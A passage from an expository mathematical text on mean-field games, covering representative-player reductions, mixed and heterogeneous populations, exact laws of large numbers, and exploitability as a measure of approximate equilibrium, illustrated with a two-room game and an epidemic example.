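Symmetry alone would reduce the equilibrium check to one player's inequality, but that inequality would be hard to check because the player's best deviation could depend on the random positions of all the other players. Negligibility keeps the flow fixed when one player deviates, so the backward recursion is enough.

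### A player who remembers gains nothing

Saldi and colleagues prove that a deviating player gains nothing against a fixed flow by using the past as well as the current state. Their proof replaces any policy π that uses the past with a policy π̃ that does not.

The new policy copies the old one's average behaviour in each state:

π̃_t(a | s) = the probability that a player who uses π takes action a at time t, given that the player is in state s at time t.

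Suppose that under π, a player at time 5 has been in the right room for a while with probability 0.3 and has just arrived there with probability 0.2, so the player is in that room with probability 0.5. Suppose also that under π, players who have been there for a while leave and those who have just arrived stay. Then under π̃, every player in the right room at time 5 leaves with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, regardless of when they arrived.

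The two policies earn the same total, by induction over time:

1. At time 0, a player has the state distribution μ_0 under either policy.
2. If the player has the same state distribution at time t under both policies, then each state-action pair also has the same probability under both, because π̃ copies the action probabilities of π in each state.
3. The next state depends only on the current state, the current action and the fixed ν_t. The state distribution at time t + 1 is therefore also the same.
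4. The two policies thus have the same occupation measure. The expected total reward is the sum of the rewards weighted by the occupation measure, so it is the same too.

A whole path can still have different probabilities under the two policies. If the reward depended on the path, for instance through a penalty for entering the same room twice, the argument would fail unless the state included the relevant part of the past.

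Step 3 also fails with finitely many players, because the next state then depends on the random empirical distribution, and a player's past can carry information about that distribution. For example, a player who caught the disease last week has reason to think that many others are ill. Saldi and colleagues therefore make a weaker claim about the N-player game, comparing the mean-field policy only with policies that use the current state and not the past.

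### When players use different policies

The definition of an MFNE assumes that everyone uses the same policy, but players in a real population may use different ones. Suppose that a share w_1 of the population uses policy π^1, a share w_2 uses π^2, and so on up to w_K, where the shares add up to 1. All players have the same rewards, transitions and starting distribution. We still need only one check rather than K, even though symmetry no longer guarantees that all players have the same gain from deviating.

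Let ν be the flow that the whole population produces, and let d^k be the occupation measure of a player who uses π^k in that flow. The population is made up of the K groups, so

ν_t(s, a) = Σ_k w_k · d_t^k(s, a).

Now read a single policy off this average, in the same way as for any flow:

π̄_t(a | s) = ν_t(s, a) / μ_t(s) wherever μ_t(s) > 0.

The policy π̄ is generally not the average of the policies π^k. Suppose half of the population goes to the right room and leaves it at the next step, while the other half stays in the left room but would remain in the right room if it were there. Under the average of the two policies, a player in the right room would leave with probability 1/2. But everyone in the right room belongs to the first half, so under π̄ the player leaves with probability 1.

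If everyone uses π̄, the population produces the same flow ν, because each d^k satisfies the constraints of the linear program in the previous section, which are linear in d^k when ν is fixed. Multiplying these constraints by w_k and adding over the groups gives the same constraints for ν, which are the flow equations for a population that uses π̄.

The rewards average in the same way. A player's expected total is the sum of the rewards weighted by the player's occupation measure, so

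Σ_k w_k · J(π^k; ν) = Σ_t Σ_{s,a} ν_t(s, a) · r_t(s, a, ν_t) = J(π̄; ν).

Write V*(ν) for the highest total that any policy can achieve against ν. This number is the same for every player, because nobody's deviation changes ν. Subtracting both sides from V*(ν) gives

Σ_k w_k · ( V*(ν) − J(π^k; ν) ) = V*(ν) − J(π̄; ν).

The left side is the population's average gain from deviating, and the right side is the gain available to a player who uses π̄ when everyone else does too. Checking the single policy π̄ therefore gives the average gain over the whole mixed population.

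No term on the left can be negative, so if the right side is 0, every group with a positive share is using a best response. If infinitely many different policies are in use, an integral replaces the sum, and an integral of 0 means that almost every player is optimising. "Almost every" allows exceptions whose total weight is zero, such as a single player in an infinite population, who can play badly without changing the flow or the average.

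In the two-room game, suppose that 40% of the players always move and 60% always stay. The average policy is to move with probability 0.4, which is the MFNE. Both groups receive 0.4, and nobody can gain. If instead half always move and half always stay, those who stay receive 0.5 and those who move receive 0.3. Each player who moves could gain 0.2 by staying, so the average gain is 0.1. If everyone moves with probability 0.5, the flow is the same, and each player receives 0.4 and could gain 0.1 by staying. The average gain is the same in the last two cases, but in the divided population only the players who move can gain, and this difference matters when ε is positive.

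A common policy can also be replaced by a divided population, so no player has to randomise in an MFNE if different players can follow different policies. For a fixed flow, the occupation measures that a player can achieve form a polytope (a higher-dimensional polygon) whose corners come from deterministic policies. Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners. A population in which each player follows a deterministic policy can therefore produce any equilibrium flow, with suitable shares for the different policies. By the identity above, each of these policies is a best response.

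### Can infinitely many players randomise independently?

If every player moves with probability 0.4, exactly 40% of the population moves in the mean-field model. With N players, the law of large numbers makes this approximately true. Economists often assume that the law holds exactly for a continuum of players who draw independently. Judd (1985), in *The law of large numbers with a continuum of IID random variables*, asked whether any such law exists.

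Each player is a point i in the interval from 0 to 1, and X_i is 1 if player i moves and 0 otherwise. The share of players who move should be the integral of X_i over the interval, but that integral exists only if the set of players who move is regular enough to have a length. Independent draws have no such regularity, because one player's draw carries no information about the draws of nearby players.

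Kolmogorov's usual construction of independent random variables assigns probabilities only to events that depend on the draws of countably many players. "40% of all players move" is not such an event, because any countable set of players has length zero and so doesn't affect the share. The construction therefore doesn't determine the share, and one can add assumptions about it without contradicting any probability the construction assigns. Judd proved that one can assume the share equals its expected value. But Sun and Zhang (2008), in *Individual Risk and Lebesgue Extension without Aggregate Uncertainty*, point out that one can equally well assume that almost all players follow an arbitrary pattern, such as players with labels up to 0.9 moving and the rest staying. Each player would then move with probability 0.4, independently of the others, and yet 90% of the population would certainly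 move.

A better construction must also avoid a difficulty with the ordinary product space. This space is the natural way to combine the set of players with the set of chance outcomes, and in it one can average over players and over chance in either order. But if the players' draws are independent and jointly measurable on this space, almost every player's draw is constant rather than random.

Sun (2006), in *The exact law of large numbers via Fubini extension*, solved both problems by enlarging the product space while keeping the property that one can average in either order. Sun's theorem states that, for draws that fit into such a space, two conditions are equivalent:

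- Almost every player's draw is independent of almost every other player's.
- In every group of players with positive weight, the distribution of outcomes is certain to equal the average of the players' individual distributions.

The second condition is the exact law of large numbers, and it holds for every group with positive weight as well as for the whole population. The ordinary interval cannot serve as the set of players, because almost every realised pattern of draws would be too irregular to measure by length. Sun and Zhang show that the interval works if one also assigns weights to additional sets of players. With these added weights, the players' draws can have any combination of distributions.

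Uhlig (1996), in *A law of large numbers for large economies*, instead changes the meaning of the integral. If n players have uncorrelated draws with variance σ², the variance of their average is σ²/n, which goes to 0 as n grows. Uhlig defines the population's average as the limit of such averages, so he never needs to measure the set of players who move in a particular realisation. *A note on the absurd law of large numbers in economics* keeps an ordinary set of players but requires probabilities to add up only over finitely many separate events, instead of countably many. Its exact law then holds for all groups.

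If 40% of the players in the two-room game always move, the choice between these constructions makes no difference, because nobody randomises and transitions are deterministic. In the epidemic model, infection is still random even if every player follows a deterministic policy, so a player-by-player description needs some exact law of large numbers.

One can also leave out the individual players, as the economist Andreu Mas-Colell did in *On a theorem of Schmeidler* (1984), which restates Schmeidler's games with a continuum of players in terms of distributions. The game is then a distribution of payoff functions across the population. An equilibrium is a joint distribution of payoff functions and actions that agrees with the given distribution of payoff functions and places all its weight on pairs in which the action is optimal for that payoff function, given the population's distribution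 of actions. There are no labels or independent draws, so the measurability problem does not arise. According to Khan, Rath and colleagues, in *Large Distributional Games with Traits*, Mas-Colell compared a fixed description of the individual players to a "straightjacket".

The flow ν in a mean-field game is the same kind of object. The test from the previous section, that every action in use must be among the best available, is Mas-Colell's second condition applied at each time and in each state. Since the flow equations are part of the definition, a theory of independent draws is needed only to interpret an MFNE as the behaviour of infinitely many separate people.

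The distribution does not record which player takes which action. Khan and colleagues call an equilibrium distribution symmetric if players with identical characteristics take the same action. They show that every equilibrium distribution has a symmetric version if there are only countably many actions and observable traits and no single combination of trait and payoff function has positive weight. The two-room game does not satisfy the last condition because all players have the same payoff function. Some of them have to move while others stay.

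Suppose instead that the cost of moving is spread evenly across players from 0.15 to 0.25. If a share p moves, then moving is better for every player whose cost is below 1 − 2p. In equilibrium, p is about 0.405 and players move if their cost is below about 0.19. Players with the same cost now act alike, and nobody has to randomise.

### Is it a game at all?

Saldi and colleagues remark that a mean-field game is, strictly speaking, a single-agent control problem with a constraint. The formal problem does have only one decision-maker, and the other players appear in it as the numbers ν_t(s, a). This is justified because each player has a negligible effect on the population.

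In a mean-field game, the agent ignores the constraint on the distribution when choosing a policy. The constraint only selects the flows that the agent's optimal policy reproduces. In an ordinary constrained control problem, the agent would instead search for the best policy among those that satisfy the constraint, which would be the planner's problem from the previous section.

The same paper also calls the equilibrium policy a "true Nash equilibrium" of the infinite-population game, and the averaging identity supports this description. If a policy is an MFNE, almost every player is optimising in any population that produces its flow, whatever mixture of policies the players use. Conversely, if almost every player in a mixed population is optimising, the policy π̄ obtained from the population's flow is an MFNE. The control formulation and the game with a continuum of players therefore have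 the same equilibrium flows.

A control problem with a fixed flow contains no other players who could react, form a group or learn. Studying these behaviours requires a model of the population as well as of the representative player.

### Players who differ

In many applications the players are not identical. For example, drivers have different destinations and firms have different costs. If there are finitely many types, making the type part of the state restores symmetry. A player's state becomes the pair (θ, s), where θ is the type and s is the original state. The type is drawn at random at time 0 and never changes, and the rewards and transition probabilities may depend on it. All players then have the same reward function, transition probabilities and starting distribution on the larger state, so it is enough to check one representative player.

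This is equivalent to checking one representative player for each type. The policy can treat each type separately, so the representative player's largest gain is the average of the types' largest gains, weighted by their shares. As with starting states, an average of 0 means that no type with a positive share can gain. Cont and Hu use separate representatives. Their game has K populations, each with its own rewards, transitions and policy, and an equilibrium requires that no population's representative can gain by changing policy, given the flows of all K populations.

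For example, suppose moving in the two-room game reduces the payoff by 0.1 for half of the players (type A) and by 0.3 for the other half (type B). If a share p of the whole population moves, the payoff from staying is p for everyone, and the payoff from moving is 0.9 − p for type A and 0.7 − p for type B. In equilibrium p = 0.45. Type A players move with probability 0.9 and get 0.45 from either choice. Type B players all stay and get 0.45, whereas moving would give them 0.25. The check takes two short calculations, one for each type.

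If every player is slightly different, there are as many types as players, and checking one representative for each type saves nothing. The usual response is to group similar players and treat each group as identical. The question is how much this distorts the result, and Cont and Hu give a bound. They start with N players who each have their own reward function R^i and transition probabilities P^i, and divide them into groups. Each group receives a common reward function and common transition probabilities, which together define a mean-field game with one population per group. Every player then uses the policy of their group. Under boundedness and Lipschitz conditions, Cont and Hu prove that

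average gain in the original game ≤ average gain in the mean-field game + ε_MF + ε_heter.

The term ε_MF is the error from replacing finitely many players by a flow, and it shrinks as the groups grow. The term ε_heter is the heterogeneity error, which comes from treating different players as identical:

ε_heter = C · ( Σ_{t=0}^{T} ε_t^R + Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} ε_t^P ).

The constant C depends on the horizon and on how strongly rewards, transitions and policies respond to changes in their inputs. The other two quantities measure how far the players are from their group's model:

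- ε_t^R is about rewards. For each player, take the largest difference between the player's own reward and the group's reward over all states and actions of all players. Then take the root mean square of these differences across players.
- ε_t^P is about transitions. It is the largest distance between any player's own transition probabilities and those of the group, again over all states and actions.

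One player with unusual rewards therefore adds little to the bound when N is large, but one with unusual transitions can raise it by the full amount.

If only the rewards differ, the players' states and actions have the same probabilities under the original rewards and the group's rewards. Replacing one set of rewards with the other therefore changes a player's expected total by at most the sum over time of that player's reward differences, whatever policy the player uses. The player's largest gain from changing policy is the difference between two such totals, so it changes by at most twice that sum. Averaging over players gives the bound with C = 2, because an average is never larger than the root mean square.

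The example with two cost types shows how loose this bound can be. Suppose a modeller treats all players as if they had the average cost of 0.2, so everyone moves with probability 0.4. Staying then gives a reward of 0.4, while moving gives 0.5 to the low-cost players and 0.3 to the high-cost players. The low-cost players expect 0.44 and could gain 0.06 by moving for certain. The high-cost players expect 0.36 and could gain 0.04 by staying. The average gain is 0.05. Every player's reward differs from the model's by at most 0.1, so the bound is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, four times the actual average gain.

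Cont and Hu apply their bound to an industry in which firms choose how much to produce and how much raw material to order. The price falls as total production rises. A share α of the firms pays c for a unit of raw material and the rest pay c′. If one representative firm with the average cost stands for all of them, the heterogeneity error is

C · (H + Q) · (T + 1) · √(α(1 − α)) · |c − c′|,

where H is the largest possible order and Q the largest possible output. With two representative firms, one for each cost, this error disappears. But each group is then smaller than the whole industry, and the bound on ε_MF increases by the factor √α + √(1 − α), which is at most about 1.41.

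A single representative firm can therefore have the better guarantee in a small industry, but not in a large one, because ε_MF shrinks as N grows and the heterogeneity error does not. Cont and Hu show that two representatives have the better guarantee once N exceeds a threshold proportional to

1 / ( α(1 − α) · (c − c′)² ).

Halving the cost difference makes this threshold four times as large. Changing the mix from half and half to 10% and 90% makes it about 2.8 times as large. These comparisons are between upper bounds, and the two models could rank differently by actual error.

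With many different firms, we also have to decide which ones to group together. Suppose each player has a list of numerical characteristics, rewards vary smoothly with them, and transitions are the same for everyone. The heterogeneity error is then at most a constant times the root-mean-square distance between the players' characteristics and their group's average. For a very large population and a fixed number of groups, minimising this bound becomes closely related to K-means clustering, a standard method that divides data points into K groups to minimise their squared distances to the group averages.

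Making the characteristics part of the state avoids the heterogeneity error, but if the population is finite and the characteristics vary continuously, the empirical distribution must approximate a distribution in more dimensions, which takes more players for the same accuracy. In Cont and Hu's general bound, the approximation error for m players is proportional to m^(−1/d) if states and actions together have d ≥ 3 dimensions. Adding d′ characteristics changes this to m^(−1/(d + d′)). With d = 3, d′ = 2 and 1,000 players, the factor rises from 0.1 to about 0.25.

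## How much slack does ε allow, and to whom?

A policy that a computer finds numerically, or that people settle into by habit, will rarely satisfy the MFNE condition exactly. The usual measure of how far it falls short is its exploitability, the most that a representative player can gain in expectation by leaving the policy while the flow stays fixed:

Expl(π) = max over π′ of J(π′; ν^π) − J(π; ν^π).

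Exploitability cannot be negative, because π is itself one of the policies π′, and it is 0 exactly when π is an MFNE. A policy with Expl(π) ≤ ε is an ε-MFNE. The term "exploitability" comes from computational game theory. Perrin, Perolat and colleagues brought it to mean-field games in *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games* (2020) to measure how close a learning algorithm has come to an equilibrium.

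Economists were already using this kind of slack by 1980, when *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (Radner, 2009) was first published. The paper studies an industry in which a fixed number of firms compete over finitely many periods and each firm settles for coming close to its best response. If the industry lasts long relative to the number of firms, cartels of any given duration can be equilibria in this sense. If there are many firms relative to the industry's lifetime, all such equilibria are close to perfect competition.

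### Slack in the two-room game

When a share p of the population moves, staying pays p and moving pays 0.8 − p. A player who uses the common policy expects (1 − p)·p + p·(0.8 − p), and the best response earns the larger of the two payoffs. Subtracting gives

Expl(p) = p·(2p − 0.8) if p ≥ 0.4,

Expl(p) = (1 − p)·(0.8 − 2p) if p ≤ 0.4.

If each player moves with probability p above 0.4, too many players move, and moving has a payoff 2p − 0.8 lower than staying. Exploitability is then p(2p − 0.8). Below 0.4, too many players stay, and exploitability is (1 − p)(0.8 − 2p). Exploitability is 0.8 if everyone stays and 1.2 if everyone moves.

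For ε = 0.1, solving the two quadratic equations shows that p is an ε-MFNE if it lies between about 0.326 and 0.5. This range includes the planner's choice p = 0.45, which gives each player a slightly higher payoff than the exact equilibrium but has an exploitability of 0.045.

### Who forgoes what

Exploitability is an average, and one can trace it to particular actions. Let V_t(s) be the highest total that a player can expect from state s at time t against the flow, which is the largest of the Q_t^ν(s, a). A player who takes action a and then plays perfectly expects Q_t^ν(s, a), so the action costs

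V_t(s) − Q_t^ν(s, a).

The player's total shortfall is the expected sum of these costs over time. To see this, set V_{T+1} = 0 and write

V_0(s_0) − Σ_t r_t = Σ_t ( V_t(s_t) − r_t − V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) ).

The terms V_1, …, V_T cancel on the right. Given the state and action at time t, the expected value of r_t + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) is Q_t^ν(s_t, a_t), so each term on the right has the cost of the action at time t as its expected value. Averaging over players gives

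Expl(π) = Σ_t Σ_{s,a} ν_t(s, a) · ( V_t(s) − Q_t^ν(s, a) ), with ν = ν^π.

These same products must all be 0 in the linear-programming test for an equilibrium. Cheng and Jaimungal (2023), in *Risk-averse mean field games*, derive the corresponding sum for a player in an N-player game. They also study risk-averse players, who do not simply maximise an expected total. For them, they define the step-by-step sum and the overall gain separately, so they have to prove how the two are related.

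In the two-room game at p = 0.5, as in the divided population of the previous section, each player in the half that moves forgoes 0.2 and the half that stays forgoes nothing, so the average is 0.1.

Because the amounts players forgo are non-negative, Markov's inequality implies that if their average is at most ε, the share of players who forgo k or more is at most ε/k. With ε = 0.1, at most half of the population forgoes 0.2 or more, and at most a tenth forgoes 1 or more. The bound cannot be improved in general, because exactly half of the players forgo 0.2 in the case p = 0.5.

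### Players who start in a bad place

Unlike an exact equilibrium, a policy with a small ε can leave players who start in a rare state with a large loss. Suppose 1% of players in the two-room game start in the right room and the rest in the left. Everyone can switch rooms at time 0 at a cost of 0.2. The policy tells players on the left to move with probability 0.404 and players on the right to move with probability 1.

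At time 1 the right room then holds 0.99 × 0.404, or about 0.4 of the population. A player who starts on the left receives 0.4 from either choice and can't gain by switching. A player who starts on the right would receive 0.6 by staying, but instead moves to the left room and receives 0.4 minus the 0.2 penalty for moving, or 0.2. That is a loss of 0.4, two thirds of what the player could have had. Exploitability is only 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, because just 1% of players start on the right.

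In general, if a policy has exploitability ε, a player who starts in state s can expect to gain at most ε/μ_0(s) by switching to another policy. Here that bound is 0.004/0.01 = 0.4, so again it can't be improved. Similarly, a player in state s at time t can expect to gain at most ε/μ_t^π(s) from then on by switching.

A stricter definition could require the gain to be at most ε from every state at every time. Perrin and colleagues mention earlier work that evaluates policies in roughly this way, and object that it gives too much importance to states that players very rarely reach. They want to measure an algorithm's progress, and an average is sensible for that. An average is less suitable for claiming that no individual has a reason to leave the policy, since the 1% in the example clearly do.

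### States that no one reaches

If players who start on the right are still told to move left, exploitability shrinks to 0 as their share does. In the original two-room game, where everyone starts on the left, "move right with probability 0.4, and move left if you start on the right" is an exact MFNE. A player who followed its instruction for the right room at time 0 would lose 0.4, but this doesn't affect the equilibrium because no player starts there.

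An exact equilibrium can therefore prescribe anything in a state that has probability 0 under the flow. *Extended Graphon Mean-Field Games in Discrete Time* (Amini, Cao and colleagues, 2026) characterises equilibrium by requiring optimality only in states that a positive share of players occupies. If the policy were suboptimal in an occupied state, a player could strictly increase their expected total reward by correcting it there. Correcting the policy in an empty state changes neither the flow nor anyone's expected reward, so every equilibrium has a version that is optimal everywhere.

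In ordinary dynamic games with few players, what a player would do in a situation that never arises can sustain an equilibrium, as when a threat of retaliation deters a rival. In a mean-field game, one player's deviation does not change the flow, so it can't trigger retaliation. The instructions for empty states therefore don't affect anyone's incentives, and replacing them with sensible ones preserves the equilibrium.

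A policy with a bad instruction for the right room is still an exact equilibrium when the model starts 0% of players there. If the model is slightly wrong and some players do start there, each of them loses 0.4.

### Stricter and looser versions

With N players, Cont and Hu distinguish the average of the players' largest gains from the largest gain of any single player. An ε-Nash equilibrium limits every player's gain to ε, whereas an average of at most ε only limits any one player's gain to Nε. Among 100 players, an average of 0.01 could mean that one player can gain 1 and the others nothing. By symmetry, the two measures agree if all players use the same policy and have the same starting distribution, but they can differ if the starting states are known.

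According to Djete and Touzi, nearly all results that derive approximate N-player equilibria from mean-field ones bound a player's gain from deviating only on average over the game's randomness, including the players' starting states. They prove a uniform bound, which holds whatever state a player starts from, for a one-period game and for continuous-time games. When the state space is unbounded, they can't always cover every starting state, so they define an (ε, δ)-Nash equilibrium, in which no player who starts within distance N^δ of the origin can gain more than ε. With 10,000 players and δ = 1/2, the guarantee covers starting states up to a distance of 100.

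The permitted values of δ depend on how the crowd influences players. If players respond to something like the crowd's average position, one player at distance R can shift that average by about R/n. This shift vanishes as n grows only if R grows more slowly than n, so δ must be below 1. If each player's influence is capped at any distance, the guarantee covers everyone. Djete and Touzi remark that their uniform result adds nothing new when the state space is compact, which includes all games with finitely many states. In a finite game, every starting state that can occur has a fixed positive probability, so if the average gain goes to 0, the gain from each of these states does too. For a given ε, though, the gain from state s can still be 1/μ_0(s) times the average gain, a factor of 100 in the example above.

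Games on networks need a different exemption. In a graphon mean-field game, players respond to their neighbours in a large network instead of to the whole population. A graphon is a function that describes the limit of such networks as they grow. Cui and Koeppl (2021), in *Learning Graphon Mean Field Games and Approximate Nash Equilibria*, define an (ε, p)-Markov-Nash equilibrium, in which at least a share 1 − p of the players can gain no more than ε and the rest may be able to gain any amount. Here p limits the share of exempt players and is not the probability of moving. They point out that the exemption is unavoidable because a few players can have very unusual neighbourhoods however large the network is.

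For example, suppose that players in the two-room game care only about neighbours in the same room, and that all players are neighbours of each other except one, who has no neighbours. In a large network, the others are almost in equilibrium if they move with probability 0.4. The isolated player never shares a room with a neighbour, so its payoff is 1 for staying and 0.8 for moving. By using the common policy, it loses 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 relative to always staying, and adding more players to the network doesn't reduce this loss.

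Cui and Koeppl argue that exempt players have little effect on the others if their share is negligible, since each player has only a small influence. The share that counts as negligible depends on ε. If 5% of the players in the ordinary two-room game always move and the others move with probability 0.4, the right room holds 0.43 of the population. The payoff from moving is then 0.06 lower than from staying, so each of the other players could gain 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.024 by always staying.

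Markov's inequality connects the average to the (ε, p) version. If the average gain is at most ε, then all but a share p of the players can gain at most ε/p. For example, an average of 0.01 guarantees that at least 90% of players can gain no more than 0.1. Conversely, if all but a share p can gain at most ε and nobody can gain more than B, then the average is at most ε + pB. Exempting a small share of players therefore has little effect on the average only if B is not too large.

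The choice of measure matters a lot for the population in which 1% of players wrongly leave the right room. The average gain is 0.004, but the worst-player gain is 0.4. If the definition exempts 1% of players, the rest satisfy it for any ε above 0.

### Slack from a wrong forecast of the flow

Players or algorithms often respond to an estimate of the flow, and the estimate may be wrong. Suppose that π is a best response to a forecast ν̃, while the flow that π actually generates is ν. Assume that transitions don't depend on the crowd and that rewards are C-Lipschitz in the flow, meaning that

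|r_t(s, a, ν_t) − r_t(s, a, ν̃_t)| ≤ C · (distance between ν_t and ν̃_t)

for every state, action and time. Let δ now stand for the sum of these distances over all times. Any fixed policy then earns nearly the same total against both flows, with a difference of at most Cδ. Let π* be a best response to the true flow. Then

J(π*; ν) ≤ J(π*; ν̃) + Cδ ≤ J(π; ν̃) + Cδ ≤ J(π; ν) + 2Cδ.

The middle step holds because π is a best response to the forecast, so the exploitability of π is at most 2Cδ. The error counts twice because the forecast can make the best alternative look worse than it is and π look better. If π is only within ε_0 of a best response to the forecast, the bound becomes ε_0 + 2Cδ.

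In the two-room game, only the room shares at time 1 affect rewards. If we measure distance by the largest error in either share, then C = 1. Suppose everyone expects 40% of players to move, which makes every policy a best response, and each player then moves with probability 0.45. The forecast error is 0.05 and the bound is 0.1, while the actual exploitability is 0.045. If everyone expects 35% to move, they all move. The error is then 0.65, and the bound of 1.3 is close to the actual exploitability of 1.2.

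If transitions depend on the crowd, a small error can grow over time. In the epidemic model from earlier, suppose everyone socialises and the forecast starts from an infected share of 0.1% when the true share is 0.2%. After ten steps the forecast is about 2.8% and the true share about 5.4%, so the error has grown from 0.1 to 2.6 percentage points. *On Imitation in Mean-Field Games* (Ramponi, He and colleagues, 2023) found a similar contrast for a learner that copies the behaviour of a population in equilibrium. When only rewards depend on the crowd, its guarantees are similar to those for copying a single agent, where the loss grows at most with the square of the horizon. When transitions depend on the crowd too, its upper bounds grow exponentially with the horizon, though the actual loss may never be that large.

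An error in the modelled rewards also counts at most twice towards ε, as did the error from treating different players as identical in the previous section. For games with separate players, Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002) similarly prove in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* that an exact equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are within ε/2 of the true ones is an ε-equilibrium of the true game. They suggest using ε-equilibria to be sure of not missing any equilibrium of the true game.

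The converse holds only for policies without randomisation. For example, a player who chooses between payoffs of 2 and 1, and picks the worse one with probability 0.01, gives up 0.01 on average. If we change each payoff by at most 0.005, the second action is still worse, so this behaviour is not exactly optimal in any such nearby game.

### Slack from an entropy bonus

Many algorithms deliberately add a small reward for randomising. At each decision the player receives τ·H on top of the ordinary reward, where τ > 0 is a weight and H is the entropy of the action probabilities:

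H = −Σ_a π_t(a | s) · log π_t(a | s).

Entropy is 0 when one action is certain and reaches a maximum of log|A| when all |A| actions are equally likely. With the entropy bonus, each flow has a single best response, which gives every action a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q includes the later bonuses. This removes the ties that make exact best responses awkward. It also removes the jumps, because a small change in the flow changes the best response only slightly.

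Suppose that π is an equilibrium of the game with the bonus, and let π′ be any other policy. Against the flow ν^π,

J(π; ν^π) + (bonus of π) ≥ J(π′; ν^π) + (bonus of π′) ≥ J(π′; ν^π).

A player who ignores the bonus can therefore gain at most the expected bonus of π. This is at most τ log|A| per decision, or (T + 1)·τ log|A| over the whole game.

In the two-room game there is one decision that matters, and the equilibrium with the bonus solves

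p/(1 − p) = exp( (0.8 − 2p)/τ ).

For τ = 0.1 the solution is p ≈ 0.417, because the bonus pulls players slightly towards a 50–50 choice. Exploitability is about 0.014, well below the bound of 0.1 × log 2 ≈ 0.069. For τ = 0.01 the solution is p ≈ 0.402, exploitability is about 0.0016 and the bound is 0.0069.

An entropy term guarantees a unique best response in general, but a unique equilibrium also needs a large enough τ or some other condition. In their account of earlier work, Ramponi and colleagues write that the term guarantees both. The earlier game where action A pays 2x and action B pays 1 − x still has three equilibria at τ = 0.1: one with almost everyone choosing B, one with almost everyone choosing A, and one in between.

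### Is an approximate equilibrium close to an exact one?

Cheng and Jaimungal warn that, without strong assumptions, an approximate equilibrium may be far from every exact equilibrium, even when there is only one.

For example, suppose each player chooses once between cycling and driving. Driving makes the air worse for everyone, so each player receives 1 minus the share of players who drive, and drivers receive an extra 0.01 for convenience. Driving is better by 0.01 whatever the others do, so the only MFNE is for everyone to drive, which gives each player 0.01. If everyone cycles, each player receives 1 and could gain only 0.01 by driving. "Everyone cycles" is therefore a 0.01-MFNE, even though it is the opposite of the exact equilibrium. Every other policy in this game is also a 0.01-MFNE.

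A smaller ε eventually forces players towards the exact equilibrium. If players drive with probability x, exploitability is 0.01·(1 − x), so ε = 0.001 requires x to be at least 0.9. The same happens in any game with finitely many states, actions and time steps if rewards and transitions are continuous in the flow, because exploitability is then a continuous function of the policy. If a sequence of policies converges and its exploitability goes to 0, the limit has exploitability 0 and is an MFNE. Mailath and colleagues adapt an older result to show the same for dynamic games with separate players, provided that payoffs in the distant future matter little. Neither result gives a rate of convergence, so one has to know something about the game to say how close a policy with ε = 0.01 is to an equilibrium.

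Congestion supplies such a rate. Take rewards of the form r_t^0(s, a) − λν_t(s, a) with λ > 0, and transitions that don't depend on the crowd. Let ν̂ be the flow of an exact equilibrium π̂ and ν the flow of an ε-MFNE π. Then

J(π̂; ν̂) − J(π; ν̂) ≥ 0 and J(π; ν) − J(π̂; ν) ≥ −ε.

Adding these inequalities, as in the proof of uniqueness, gives

Σ_t Σ_{s,a} ( ν_t(s, a) − ν̂_t(s, a) )² ≤ ε/λ.

The flows are therefore at most √(ε/λ) apart, measured by the root of the sum of squares, so a stronger congestion effect gives a tighter bound for the same ε. The same steps in the two-room game show that p is within √(ε/2) of 0.4, which is about 0.22 for ε = 0.1. This bound is valid but loose, since the true range extends no further than 0.1 from the equilibrium. In the cycling game, pollution affects cyclists and drivers equally, and the number of drivers has no effect on the choice between cycling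 and driving. The corresponding sum is therefore 0 for any two flows, and the inequality gives no bound.

### Reward scale and horizon

Expressing a game's rewards in cents instead of dollars does not change how the players behave, but it makes the exploitability of every policy 100 times as large. Perrin and colleagues conclude that the absolute value of exploitability is not meaningful and that one should compare it with a reference point, such as the exploitability of an algorithm's starting policy. They also note that the result then depends on that policy. In the two-room game, for example, p = 0.5 has 12.5% of the exploitability of "everyone stays" but 8.3% of that of "everyone moves".

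The horizon matters because exploitability adds up losses over time. Suppose the two-room game runs for ten rounds, with everyone starting each round in the left room. If players move with probability p = 0.5 in every round, exploitability is 1, ten times its value in a single round. If ε = 0.1 for the whole game and players use the same p in every round, p must lie between about 0.392 and 0.412. But because ε limits only the total, it also permits exact equilibrium play in nine rounds and p = 0.5 in the tenth.

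Discounting makes late mistakes count for less. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the horizon is infinite and γ = 0.95. The rewards from time 150 onwards are worth at most 0.95^150/0.05, or about 0.009, in total at the start of the game. Players could follow an exact equilibrium of the game that ends just before time 150 and then do anything, and their policy would still be a 0.01-MFNE.

Mailath and colleagues therefore distinguish a gain judged before play starts from a gain judged when the player can make it. Their main example is a two-player prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times. In each round, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator loses 1. Both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect for the rest of the game. With 101 rounds and γ = 0.95, the only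 profitable deviation is to defect in the last round. The gain is 1, worth about 0.006 at the start, so these strategies form a 0.01-equilibrium when judged from the start. They give each player a discounted total of about 39.8, whereas the only exact equilibrium outcome is constant defection, which gives 0. If the players judge each gain at the time of the decision, constant defection is the only ε-equilibrium outcome for any ε below 1.

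Cooperation in this example depends on the threat to defect, which would not work in a mean-field game because the flow does not react to one defector. Discounting has the same effect in both settings. Limiting the gain at the time of each decision requires a bound on V_t(s) − V_t^π(s), without the factor γ^t, for the states that players reach. Here V_t^π(s) is what π earns from state s at time t onwards.

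## How is exploitability computed?

If the model is known and small enough to store in tables, a computer can find the exact exploitability of a policy π with one pass forward in time and one pass backward.

1. Run the flow equations forward from μ_0 with everyone using π, and store the flow ν^π.
2. Compute the rewards r_t(s, a, ν_t^π) and transition probabilities P_t(s′ | s, a, ν_t^π), and keep them fixed from here on.
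3. Solve the single-player problem backward from time T. This gives the highest total V_0(s) that a player can expect from each starting state, and the best value is Σ_s μ_0(s) V_0(s).
4. Evaluate π in the same frozen flow. No further recursion is necessary, because J(π; ν^π) is the sum of ν_t^π(s, a) · r_t(s, a, ν_t^π) over all times, states and actions.
5. Subtract the result of step 4 from the best value.

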